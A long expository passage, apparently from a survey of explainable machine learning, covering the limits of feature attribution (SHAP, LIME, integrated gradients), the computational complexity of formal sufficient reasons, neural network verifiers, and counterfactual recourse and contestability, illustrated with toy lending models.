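$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X),$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline. It is linear if it treats separate effects separately. When a model is a sum of functions that each use one input, every input must get the score that its own function would get alone.

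Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution like a statistician who has to choose between two hypotheses. For example, the output might rise with the applicant's credit score near its present value, or it might fall. The reader knows what class of models the lender uses, sees the attribution and picks one hypothesis by any rule they like. Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they switch to the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both, and one who always picks the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. Any such guess has a specificity of exactly one minus its sensitivity. The theorem states that a reader with a complete and linear attribution can do no better:

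$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the credit score runs from 0 to 1, with the applicant at 0.5 and the baseline at 0. By completeness, the attribution equals $f(0.5)-f(0)$. If this is +0.4, the reader knows that the model's output is 0.4 higher at the applicant's score than at the baseline, but not how it changes in between. The output could rise steadily, or it could peak at 0.3 and be falling at 0.5. Models with more inputs have the same problem because of linearity. If such a model responds only to the credit score, the score gets the same attribution as in the one-input case.

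The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include such bent curves, such as neural networks of moderate size, and a baseline with values outside the neighbourhood. The toy lender's inputs have only two values each, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it, but both mistaken conclusions appear in its table. When the baseline is the population, income scores +1/6, yet this applicant would have been refused with or without a stable income. When the baseline is an applicant with none of the statements true, the default scores 0, yet a clean record would have led to approval.

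A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models. For the curves $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution at $x=1$ has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For each network, they took 20 examples and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They thus measured directly whether raising the input raises the output on average, and whether the output is sensitive to the input at all.

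SHAP and integrated gradients did little better or worse than random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because both use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, but no method beat guessing on the image data. Integrated gradients also did better when the baseline was each input's minimum value rather than zero, though nobody could have known that in advance.

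### Running the model instead

One way to learn how a model responds near an input is to run it on nearby values. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the question is whether changing one input by up to 5% can ever move the output by 1%. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that 5% interval. Each randomly chosen test value therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting a change, and a dozen test values will detect one more than nine times out of ten. If the output is constant, the test never reports a change.

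Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate about 20,000 runs, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. The method also requires a precise question, which may be an advantage, since much of the trouble with attributions comes from using one set of scores to answer several different questions.

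Some uses of attribution remain valid despite the theorem. Attributions can still divide the gap between an output and a stated baseline among the inputs, because completeness guarantees that the scores add up to that gap. The theorem also does not apply to linear models. With independent inputs, the SHAP value in a linear model is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so a reader who knows the baseline can work out the weight $w_i$ whenever the applicant differs from the average. Attributions can also serve as hints. The engineer who sees "Posting" at the top of a list can delete the word and run the classifier again.

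Some later papers misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, says the theorem proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But SHAP has both properties, and the theorem describes what follows from having them.

### How often attributions disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. It bothered them when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did.

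Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data:

- On a table with seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.
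- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).
- On single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, as the first two rows of the loan table show for income. People mistakenly treat the methods as competing answers to the same question. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

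One response is to train the model until the explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still both be misleading about the user's question.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions and found that the rank correlation between their attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. The rate ranged from under 20% on a simple dataset about banknotes to over 60% on a text dataset with 856 features. Caraker and colleagues retrained the same kind of model with different random seeds and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The rankings are unstable because features are correlated. If income and the ratio of debt to income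 carry nearly the same information, which one the model relies on more depends on chance.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is less suitable for an applicant who was refused a loan, because only one of those models made the decision. If that model relied on income, the applicant should be told so, even if another random seed would have produced a different model.

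### What attributions cost to compute

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's expected output for every subset of its inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million.

Sampling takes much less computation. A program can draw a random order and a random member of the baseline population, then record how the output changes when income is added. For the toy lender, every draw gives 0 or 1, and the average approaches 1/6. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,400 draws, each requiring two runs of the model, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws per input are enough for a standard error of 0.01, however many inputs there are. Sampling can still require a lot of computation. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used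 500 subsets and 100 baseline examples for each explanation, or up to 50,000 combinations.

The other methods need fewer runs. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), integrated gradients comes within 5% of the exact integral after 20 to 300 gradient steps. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by a large image classifier took them about ten minutes.

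For some models, a program can use the model's structure to compute exact Shapley values quickly. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, note that this is possible for decision trees, while for neural networks the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. They show that fast computation is also possible for tensor trains, which represent a huge table of outputs as a chain of small linked tables. With enough processors working in parallel, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size. The same result covers tree ensembles and linear models, because a program can translate them into tensor trains.

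Marzouk and colleagues also studied neural networks whose weights and internal values are all +1 or −1. Computing the scores exactly for these networks takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, but stays hard if only the number of layers is fixed. This could guide the design of networks that are easier to explain, although ordinary networks are wide and use many more values. Exact computation removes only the sampling error, so the scores still depend on the choice of baseline and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies.

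### Repairs, and the questions that scores can answer

Some researchers adapt the scoring method to the question being asked. SHAP can give different scores to models that behave identically near an input. To address this, *VARSHAP* (2025) replaces SHAP's distant baseline with a measure based on how the output varies near the input. This suits someone who asks about small changes, but it doesn't compare an applicant with a population or another applicant.

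*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a recipient needs to know for the scores to be informative. An explanation is informative in this sense if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone had left open. SHAP is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, because a deep enough tree can match the scores and still give any outputs on any finite set of other inputs. Providing any finite number of additional SHAP explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth.

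Background knowledge can make scores much more informative. Suppose the applicant refused by the toy lender knows that it counts true statements but not how many it requires. The refusal rules out a threshold of one. If the threshold were three, the lender would approve only an eighth of the population, and the scores would add up to −1/8. They add up to −1/2, so the threshold must be two, and the applicant now knows the whole rule. The applicant could not work this out without knowing that the lender counts statements, so a lender that sends out scores should also say what kind of model produced them. Günther and colleagues add that being informative is only a minimum requirement, and that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

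Attribution is therefore a good way to show how an output differs from a given baseline and how that difference divides among the inputs. It can also help an engineer choose which inputs to test first. It can show what happens if an input changes only when the reader knows that the model is simple enough. Otherwise, it is better to run the model with the change.

It is also a poor answer to "Which facts settled the decision?" *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can mislead people about which inputs matter more. In a mild example from the toy lender, a default and a short history are enough to settle the refusal, whatever the income, yet income scores +1/6. That score doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what settled the decision, though one could defend it because a stable income does improve an average person's chances.

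*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes fixing the scores by changing the function $v$. For example, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the values in $S$ determine the decision by themselves, and 0 otherwise. Income then scores 0, and the default and the short history score 1/2 each, without using a baseline population. But calculating these scores requires finding which sets of values determine the decision, and that can be hard for a large model.

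## How hard it is to compute guaranteed reasons for one decision

A proof can show that a default and a short history settled the toy lender's refusal, meaning that nothing else about the applicant could have changed the result while those two facts stayed the same. Attribution scores cannot offer such a proof. Explanations with this guarantee are easy to define, but for many models, finding them takes a great deal of computation.

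### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose a model $f$ gives the decision $f(x)$ to an applicant with inputs $x$. A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of inputs whose values fix the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z,$$

where $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ takes its values in $S$ from the applicant and all its other values from $z$. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can reverse the decision if they change and everything else stays the same:

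$$f(z_S;x_{\bar S})\neq f(x)\quad\text{for at least one input } z.$$

The refused applicant is (1, 0, 0). If we fix the default and the short history, at most one of the three statements can be true, so the lender always refuses. If we fix only the income and the default, a long history would lead to approval, so those two are not sufficient. Similarly, the income and the short history are not sufficient, because having no default would lead to approval. The default and the short history together are therefore the only sufficient reason, apart from the full list of inputs. Each of them is also a contrastive reason by itself, because the lender approves if we change only the default, giving (1, 1, 0), or only the history, giving (1, 0, 1).

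Every sufficient reason must include at least one input from every contrastive reason, because otherwise someone could reverse the decision without changing the supposedly sufficient inputs. Some algorithms use this fact to compute sufficient reasons from contrastive ones.

The full list of an applicant's inputs is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so researchers look for short reasons. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any input stops it being sufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer inputs. A second imaginary lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and anyone with both a default and a short history. For an applicant with all three problems, "default and short history" is a minimal sufficient reason, since neither is enough alone. It is not the smallest, because "bankrupt" is sufficient by itself.

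### Why checking a reason is costly

The simplest way to check a claimed sufficient reason is to try every combination of the other inputs. With 30 yes-or-no inputs and 5 of them fixed, there are $2^{25}=33{,}554{,}432$ combinations. A computer that runs the model a million times a second would try them all in about half a minute. With 100 inputs and 5 fixed, it would need more than a quadrillion years. The search can stop early if it finds a combination that gives a different decision, since that refutes the claim, but a proof has to cover every combination.

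Some models allow a shortcut. In a linear model, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold, a program can set every free input to the value most likely to reverse the decision and run the model once. For the toy lender, the program keeps the applicant's default and short history fixed and sets the income to stable. The total is 1, so the lender still refuses. In a decision tree, which tests inputs in sequence and ends each path in a decision, the program can skip the branches that contradict the fixed values and check that the remaining paths all end in the same decision. Neural networks generally have no such shortcut, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

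Complexity theory makes these differences exact. In this theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". One example is "Can changes to at most three inputs reverse this refusal?", since anyone given the changes can run the model to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

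If a claimed sufficient reason is not actually sufficient, a single counterexample is enough to confirm this quickly. Questions whose "no" answers can be confirmed quickly form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are as difficult as the hardest questions in NP.

Deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most five inputs appears to be harder still. Even someone given the right five inputs has to check every combination of values for the others. This problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP. Problems in this class would be in NP if we had an instant solver for NP problems.

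### Results by type of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies these problems for linear models, decision trees and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the classification to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models.

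| Model | Check a sufficient reason | Find a smallest contrastive reason | Find a smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of a few trees | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of any number of trees | coNP-hard | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |
| Neural network | coNP-hard | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |

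For a linear model, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards the decision, then take them from the top until they guarantee it whatever the other inputs are. A decision tree has no equivalent ranking, so the program may have to search through sets of inputs. It can quickly check whether one set guarantees the decision, but 100 inputs have more than 17 trillion subsets of ten.

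The difficulty for ensembles depends on how many models vote. Every applicant ends up at exactly one endpoint of each tree, so a program can go through combinations of endpoints instead of combinations of inputs. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred such trees have $10^{200}$. With many trees, the problems stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. Linear models lose their advantage much sooner, since checking a sufficient reason is already coNP-hard for an ensemble of two.

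Bassan, Amir and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when explanations matter. This is useful advice, but it comes from theory, and a developer would still have to test whether the smaller ensemble predicts as well.

### Easy to read, hard to explain briefly

The decision tree is a standard example of an interpretable model because anyone can follow an applicant's path from the first question to the decision. The answers along the path always form a sufficient reason, but the reason may be longer than necessary. If we draw the toy lender as a tree with income as the first question, the refused applicant's path includes all three inputs, although income is irrelevant to the refusal. A program can quickly remove income from the reason.

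A short reason is harder to find for the bankruptcy lender. Suppose its tree checks defaults first and then history. It refuses the applicant with all three problems after these two checks, and neither result is enough alone. The shorter reason, "bankrupt", is not on that path, so a program has to examine the rest of the tree to find it. That search can take very long in a large tree with many inputs.

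A model can be easy to read even when the shortest explanation of its decision is hard to compute. Barceló and colleagues treat the difficulty of computing explanations as a formal measure of interpretability, though they don't claim it is the definitive one. By this measure, neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable on every task. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, but counting how many combinations of the free inputs lead to approval is easier for trees.

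### What worst-case hardness does not show

A hardness result means that, under the standard assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every model of a given type. A particular model may still be easy. For example, if a lender's model uses 20 yes-or-no inputs, a program can run it on all of the million or so combinations, store the answers in a table and use the table to find the smallest reasons, however complicated the model is.

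Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and suggest looking for properties that make a model hard to explain in practice. The number of trees in an ensemble is one such property. Researchers translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and pass them to general-purpose solvers, whose search methods can exploit regularities that a worst-case analysis ignores.

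The task is also much easier if the reason doesn't have to be the smallest one. A program can start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time, putting an input back whenever the rest no longer guarantee the decision. This produces a minimal reason after one check per input. For the toy lender, the program removes income, then finds that it must keep both the default and the short history. The method is fast for linear models, decision trees and ensembles of a few trees, but each check can be hard for a neural network.

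### How large a network verifiers can handle

Programs called verifiers do the checks on neural networks. A verifier calculates a range for each internal value, layer by layer, as the free inputs vary. In an example from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), a small network given the inputs (0, 1, 1) scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If the last two inputs stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are a sufficient reason for class 2.

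In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often too wide to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular internal unit is on and one where it is off, and calculates narrower ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so verifiers usually have a time limit.

Published tests on images also use a weaker guarantee than the definition above. Their guarantee covers only small changes to each free pixel, for example up to 5% of the range from black to white. A comparable guarantee for a loan applicant would be that the refusal stands if their income changes only slightly.

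*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports how long its program takes on networks of different sizes. The table gives averages for 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits.

| Network | Internal units | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 10% | 71 | 21 seconds |
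| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer image network | Up to 25,000 | 25% | 248 | 45 minutes |
| Seven-layer image network | Up to 230,000 | 25% | 452 | 4 hours |

On small colour photographs, the seven-layer network took seven hours per image. The reasons for the two larger networks are also not very informative. The verifier had 60 seconds for each check and never found a counterexample, so none of the 452 pixels has been shown to be necessary. An explanation that includes more than half of the picture tells a reader little about the decision, even if it is proved sufficient.

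De Palma and colleagues therefore propose sorting the pixels into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those for which the search finds a change that reverses the decision, and those that remain undecided. Later checks let the undecided pixels vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the seven-layer network, this took 74 minutes per digit, put about 207 pixels in the second group and left 249 undecided. This seems more honest than a single list, because the reader can see which pixels the verifier ran out of time to decide.

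Other researchers reduce the work by simplifying the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge internal units that behave alike, so that a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. When a proof fails, they undo some of the merging. For one network that classifies traffic signs, this cut the average time per image from 6.5 hours to 2.8. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes a different type of proved explanation that needs only one solver query instead of one per input, but its prototype slows down considerably as networks get deeper.

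### The price of exact minimality

A program can save more time by accepting a reason that is proved sufficient but may contain a few unnecessary inputs. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing many inputs at once. Inputs that are unnecessary individually can't always be removed together. If an applicant satisfies all three of the toy lender's conditions, any one can be dropped without endangering the approval, but dropping two can lead to a refusal. FAME therefore calculates a limit on the joint effect of a group of inputs before removing the group.

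On four small image networks, FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per image, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for VeriX+, a leading earlier program that looks for minimal reasons. FAME's reasons were also shorter on three of the four networks. This is possible because a minimal reason can be much longer than the shortest one.

Boumazouza and colleagues then used VeriX+ to make FAME's reasons exactly minimal. On one network for handwritten digits, the average reason shrank from 122 pixels to 114, while the time rose from 6 seconds to 34. On a traffic-sign network, the average reason stayed at 322 pixels, while the time rose from 7 seconds to 138. Few users would want to wait that much longer to be certain that a reason is minimal. FAME also produced reasons for a small residual network, a deeper design on which exact methods are impractical, but all these networks are tiny by 2026 standards.

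### Settling for a high probability

A strict sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has. One absurd exception can force another input into the reason. A probabilistic reason avoids this by requiring only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other inputs come from a stated population:

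$$\Pr_{z}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big)\geq\delta.$$

In the population where each of the toy lender's statements is true of half the people, three quarters of those with a default are refused, so "default" alone is a sufficient reason at the 75% level. As with attribution scores, the result depends on the population. If 90% of people had a stable income and, independently, 90% had a long history, only 19% of those with a default would be refused.

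Probabilistic reasons can be shorter than strict ones, but finding a minimal one is harder. Unlike a strict sufficient reason, a probabilistic one can fail to meet its target after an input is added. For example, adding the applicant's stable income to "default" lowers the probability of refusal from 75% to 50%. A program that removes one input at a time can therefore stop at a long reason even when a shorter one would meet the target. For decision trees, a minimal strict reason can be found quickly, but Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a minimal probabilistic one is NP-hard.

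Estimating the probability for a given set of inputs is much easier. If a program tries 10,000 random combinations of the free inputs and the decision never changes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of combinations are exceptions. In the example with 25 free inputs, that could still leave about 10,000 exceptions.

Anchors, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, uses sampling to look for nearly sufficient reasons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that Anchors took about a second or less per image, while their own method, which proves that its reasons are sufficient, took from two minutes to almost three hours. But when they checked the reasons from Anchors on three image datasets, only 25%, 3% and 17% were strictly sufficient. Anchors was not meant to provide certainty, so its reasons should not be presented as guaranteed.

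Bassan, Huang and Katz put strict and probabilistic reasons into one framework, where the task is always to find a small set of inputs that scores at least $\delta$ on a suitable measure. They also apply it to whole models. The measure is then the probability that two applicants get the same decision, when the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn at random from those who share the first one's values on the chosen inputs. For the toy lender, this probability is 50% with no chosen inputs, 62.5% with one, 75% with two and 100% with all three.

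This average never falls when an input is added, so removing inputs one at a time always ends in a minimal set. If the population is a fixed list of recorded cases, the procedure is fast even for neural networks. Surprisingly, a minimal probabilistic reason can therefore be easier to compute for a whole model than for one of its decisions. An auditor can use such a reason to see which inputs matter on average, but a refused applicant needs to know which ones mattered in their own case.

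### Who should pay for a proof

A lender with a points system can compute a smallest sufficient reason for every refusal with very little computation. When an applicant asks what determined the decision, the lender should give this reason rather than attribution scores. With a decision tree, the lender can take the applicant's path through the tree and remove the answers that aren't needed to guarantee the decision.

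Proofs also help an auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's postcode could have changed a refusal. If a strict sufficient reason leaves out the postcode, no other postcode would have led to approval while the facts in the reason stayed the same. Testing a sample of inputs cannot completely rule out such a postcode. However, the proof covers only one decision, and the facts in the reason may be closely related to where the applicant lives.

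Bassan, Elboher and colleagues recommend proved reasons for safety-critical uses, where someone has to certify the explanation. Proving a reason takes almost three hours per traffic sign, so 100 images would take about 12 days on one machine. That may be acceptable before a system goes into service, but it is far too slow for a car that has to recognise signs as it drives. An engineer who is only looking for a fault can usually start with a sampled reason, since they will test the suspected cause anyway.

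Nobody can yet get this kind of proof for a large language model's answer. The largest network De Palma and colleagues tested has 17 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. Their program also works only on a simpler type of network, and they expect that extending it to other types will require better verifiers.

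## Telling a person how to change or challenge a decision

The applicant whom the toy lender refused can respond in two ways. One is to accept the lender's judgement as sound and find out how to get approved next time, which researchers call recourse. The other is to show that the refusal was wrong and make the lender reverse it. A decision is contestable if people can do this. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestability as an attempt to change a past one.

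### Finding the nearest approval

Most recourse methods produce a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Given an applicant $x$ and a model $f$, a program searches for

$$x^{\mathrm{cf}}=\underset{y\in C(x)}{\arg\min}\; d(x,y)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(y)=\text{approve}.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of inputs, and $C(x)$ contains the sets of inputs this applicant could realistically have. The lender can use $C(x)$ to rule out a lower age or a sudden doubling of income, or to limit how many inputs may change. The search only requires running the model, so the lender doesn't have to reveal its parameters. Finding the nearest set of inputs can be hard for a large model, and many tools return a close one instead.

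A single change, either no default or a long history, would get the toy lender's applicant approved. The two changes are equally small, but the applicant can get a longer history by waiting and can't undo a default that really happened. Neither change shows whether the refusal was right, because both counterfactuals would be the same whether the applicant would have repaid in full or defaulted again.

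When the inputs are numbers, the nearest approval depends on how the program scales them. Suppose a second lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five for every year of credit history, and approves at 60 points. An applicant with £40,000 and two years of history has 50 points, and could reach 60 with either £10,000 more income or two more years of history. If the program treats £1,000 and one year as equal distances, the extra history is nearer (a distance of 2, against 10 for the income). If it divides each change by the typical spread among applicants, say £20,000 and two years, the extra income is nearer (0.5, against 1 for the history). Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore determines which change the applicant is advised to make, even though the lender's model is the same.

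### When following the advice does not help

A counterfactual describes a different applicant without showing how to become that person. Huang and Grote point out that inputs often affect each other. If the second lender also gave points for years in the same job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid one would gain points for income and lose them for job tenure. Some researchers therefore search for the easiest action instead of the nearest input. This requires a causal model of the inputs.

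An action can also improve an applicant's score without making repayment more likely. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, mentions cancelling credit cards as a step a refused applicant might be able to take. If a model has learned that people with many cards default more often, cancelling two could turn a refusal into an approval, but the applicant's income and debts would stay the same. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, count this as a failure because they think recourse should change the true state of affairs along with the decision, so that the applicant gets the loan and also repays it.

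Advice that only improves the score may also stop working. Once thousands of applicants have cancelled their cards, having few cards no longer predicts repayment well, and the lender's next model may give it no weight. König and colleagues analyse this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) and recommend advising people to change only things that cause repayment.

The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it takes the applicant just past the approval threshold. Someone who waits two years to reach 60 points will be refused again if the lender has meanwhile raised the threshold to 65. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. Otherwise, "you would have been approved" describes a model that may no longer be in use when the applicant returns.

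### Why similar people can get opposite advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that it is sometimes impossible to give similar applicants similar advice, even though this seems a reasonable thing to want.

Suppose a lender offers only loans of up to 12 months or at least 36 months, and applicants can change the length they ask for by at most 14 months. Someone who asks for 20 months can get a loan only by shortening the request, because 36 months is too far away, while someone who asks for 28 months can get one only by lengthening it. Someone who asks for between 22 and 26 months can do either.

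We can write the advice as a number that is negative for "shorten" and positive for "lengthen". It has to be negative at 20 months and positive at 28. If it never jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere between 22 and 26. But zero means "change nothing", which is bad advice for someone who could get a loan by moving in either direction. So the advice must either jump somewhere or be wrong for some applicants.

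Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach an input that improves the outcome enough, the method's scores point towards such an input. They call it robust if its scores change continuously with the input. They prove that, for any limit on how far people can move and any non-trivial standard of "enough" that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The result also covers counterfactuals, since subtracting the original input from the counterfactual one gives a score for each feature.

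Counterfactuals always provide recourse where it exists, so their advice can change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. Methods whose scores change smoothly sometimes give no useful direction. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored every pixel zero, although a darker background would have solved the problem.

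The conflict disappears if the person wants an approval and the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Points systems like the second lender's have this property. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise with most more complicated models, including linear ones with a squared input added. They suggest giving people a set of options instead of one, which also seems best for the toy lender's applicant. The jump does little harm to an individual, because the advice on both sides of it is correct. It matters more to a regulator who treats stability as a sign of quality, because the regulator would mark down methods that reliably provide recourse.

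### Four levels of error

Contesting a refusal requires a standard for what counts as a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues use the lender's own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. It therefore estimates the chance of repayment from the inputs and approves anyone above a threshold $\tau$. If $p(x)$ is the true proportion of people with inputs $x$ who repay, the decision that the inputs warrant is

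$$d(x)=1\ \text{ if } p(x)>\tau,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The actual decision uses an estimate $\hat p$ instead of $p$, and recorded inputs $\tilde x$ that may differ from the true ones. Errors therefore fall into four levels, ordered from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Further facts about the applicant |
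| Epistemic | The applicant's true inputs warranted an approval | A wrong input, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Contestable somewhere | The lender decides wrongly about some similar applicant | Counterfactuals, or rules such as those from Anchors |
| Inaccurate somewhere | The estimate is wrong for some similar applicant | LIME |

The top two levels can conflict. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people with a certain set of inputs repay. Refusing them all is correct on the second level, but wrong on the first for the 70% who would have repaid.

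### Why odd explanations are weak evidence

People often hope to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. In one example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, for no obvious reason. The tree was a poor model. It was correct 68% of the time, while calling every applicant creditworthy would have been correct about 70% of the time.

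Even so, the oddity doesn't show that this applicant deserved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts establish at most one of the bottom two levels, and show why with a small example. Each applicant has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repayment, and the lender should approve applicants with $x$ of at least 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates that chance as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2-2x$ when it is above, so it approves applicants with $x$ between 0.25 and 0.75.

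An applicant at 0.2 is refused a loan and given the counterfactual that someone at 0.26 would have been approved. If such similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong. Here the error is the approval at 0.26, so the applicant has found a real error but still has no claim to a loan.

LIME fits a linear formula to the model near an applicant. In that formula, the estimate falls as $x$ rises around 0.6. It should rise, so the model is inaccurate there, provided the formula fits the model closely enough. Even so, the lender correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

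Anchors, which looks for conditions that almost guarantee the decision, might report that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who knows that people below 0.5 are bad risks can infer that approving someone at 0.49 is an error, but the approval of an applicant at 0.55 is still correct. The common-sense rule doesn't cover that applicant. If a correct rule did, and it called for the opposite decision, the applicant could prove the decision wrong from the rule alone, without any explanation of the model.

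### Evidence that justifies a reversal

An incorrect input is the clearest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. Suppose the toy lender's applicant never defaulted, but a credit agency put someone else's default on the applicant's file. The true inputs are (1, 1, 0), which the lender's rule approves. Once the applicant proves the record is wrong, the lender can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own rule.

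Correcting a record doesn't always reverse the decision. An applicant with no stable income, a short credit history and a default recorded in error would still be refused after the default was removed. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data the lender used and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about a person. Training involves arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and a lender could easily have ended up with a different model of the same accuracy. Suppose it trains 100 such models and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60% of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40% are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of deciding this case wrongly:

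$$\Pr(\text{wrong})\ \geq\ \min\{\Pr(\text{approve}),\,\Pr(\text{refuse})\}.$$

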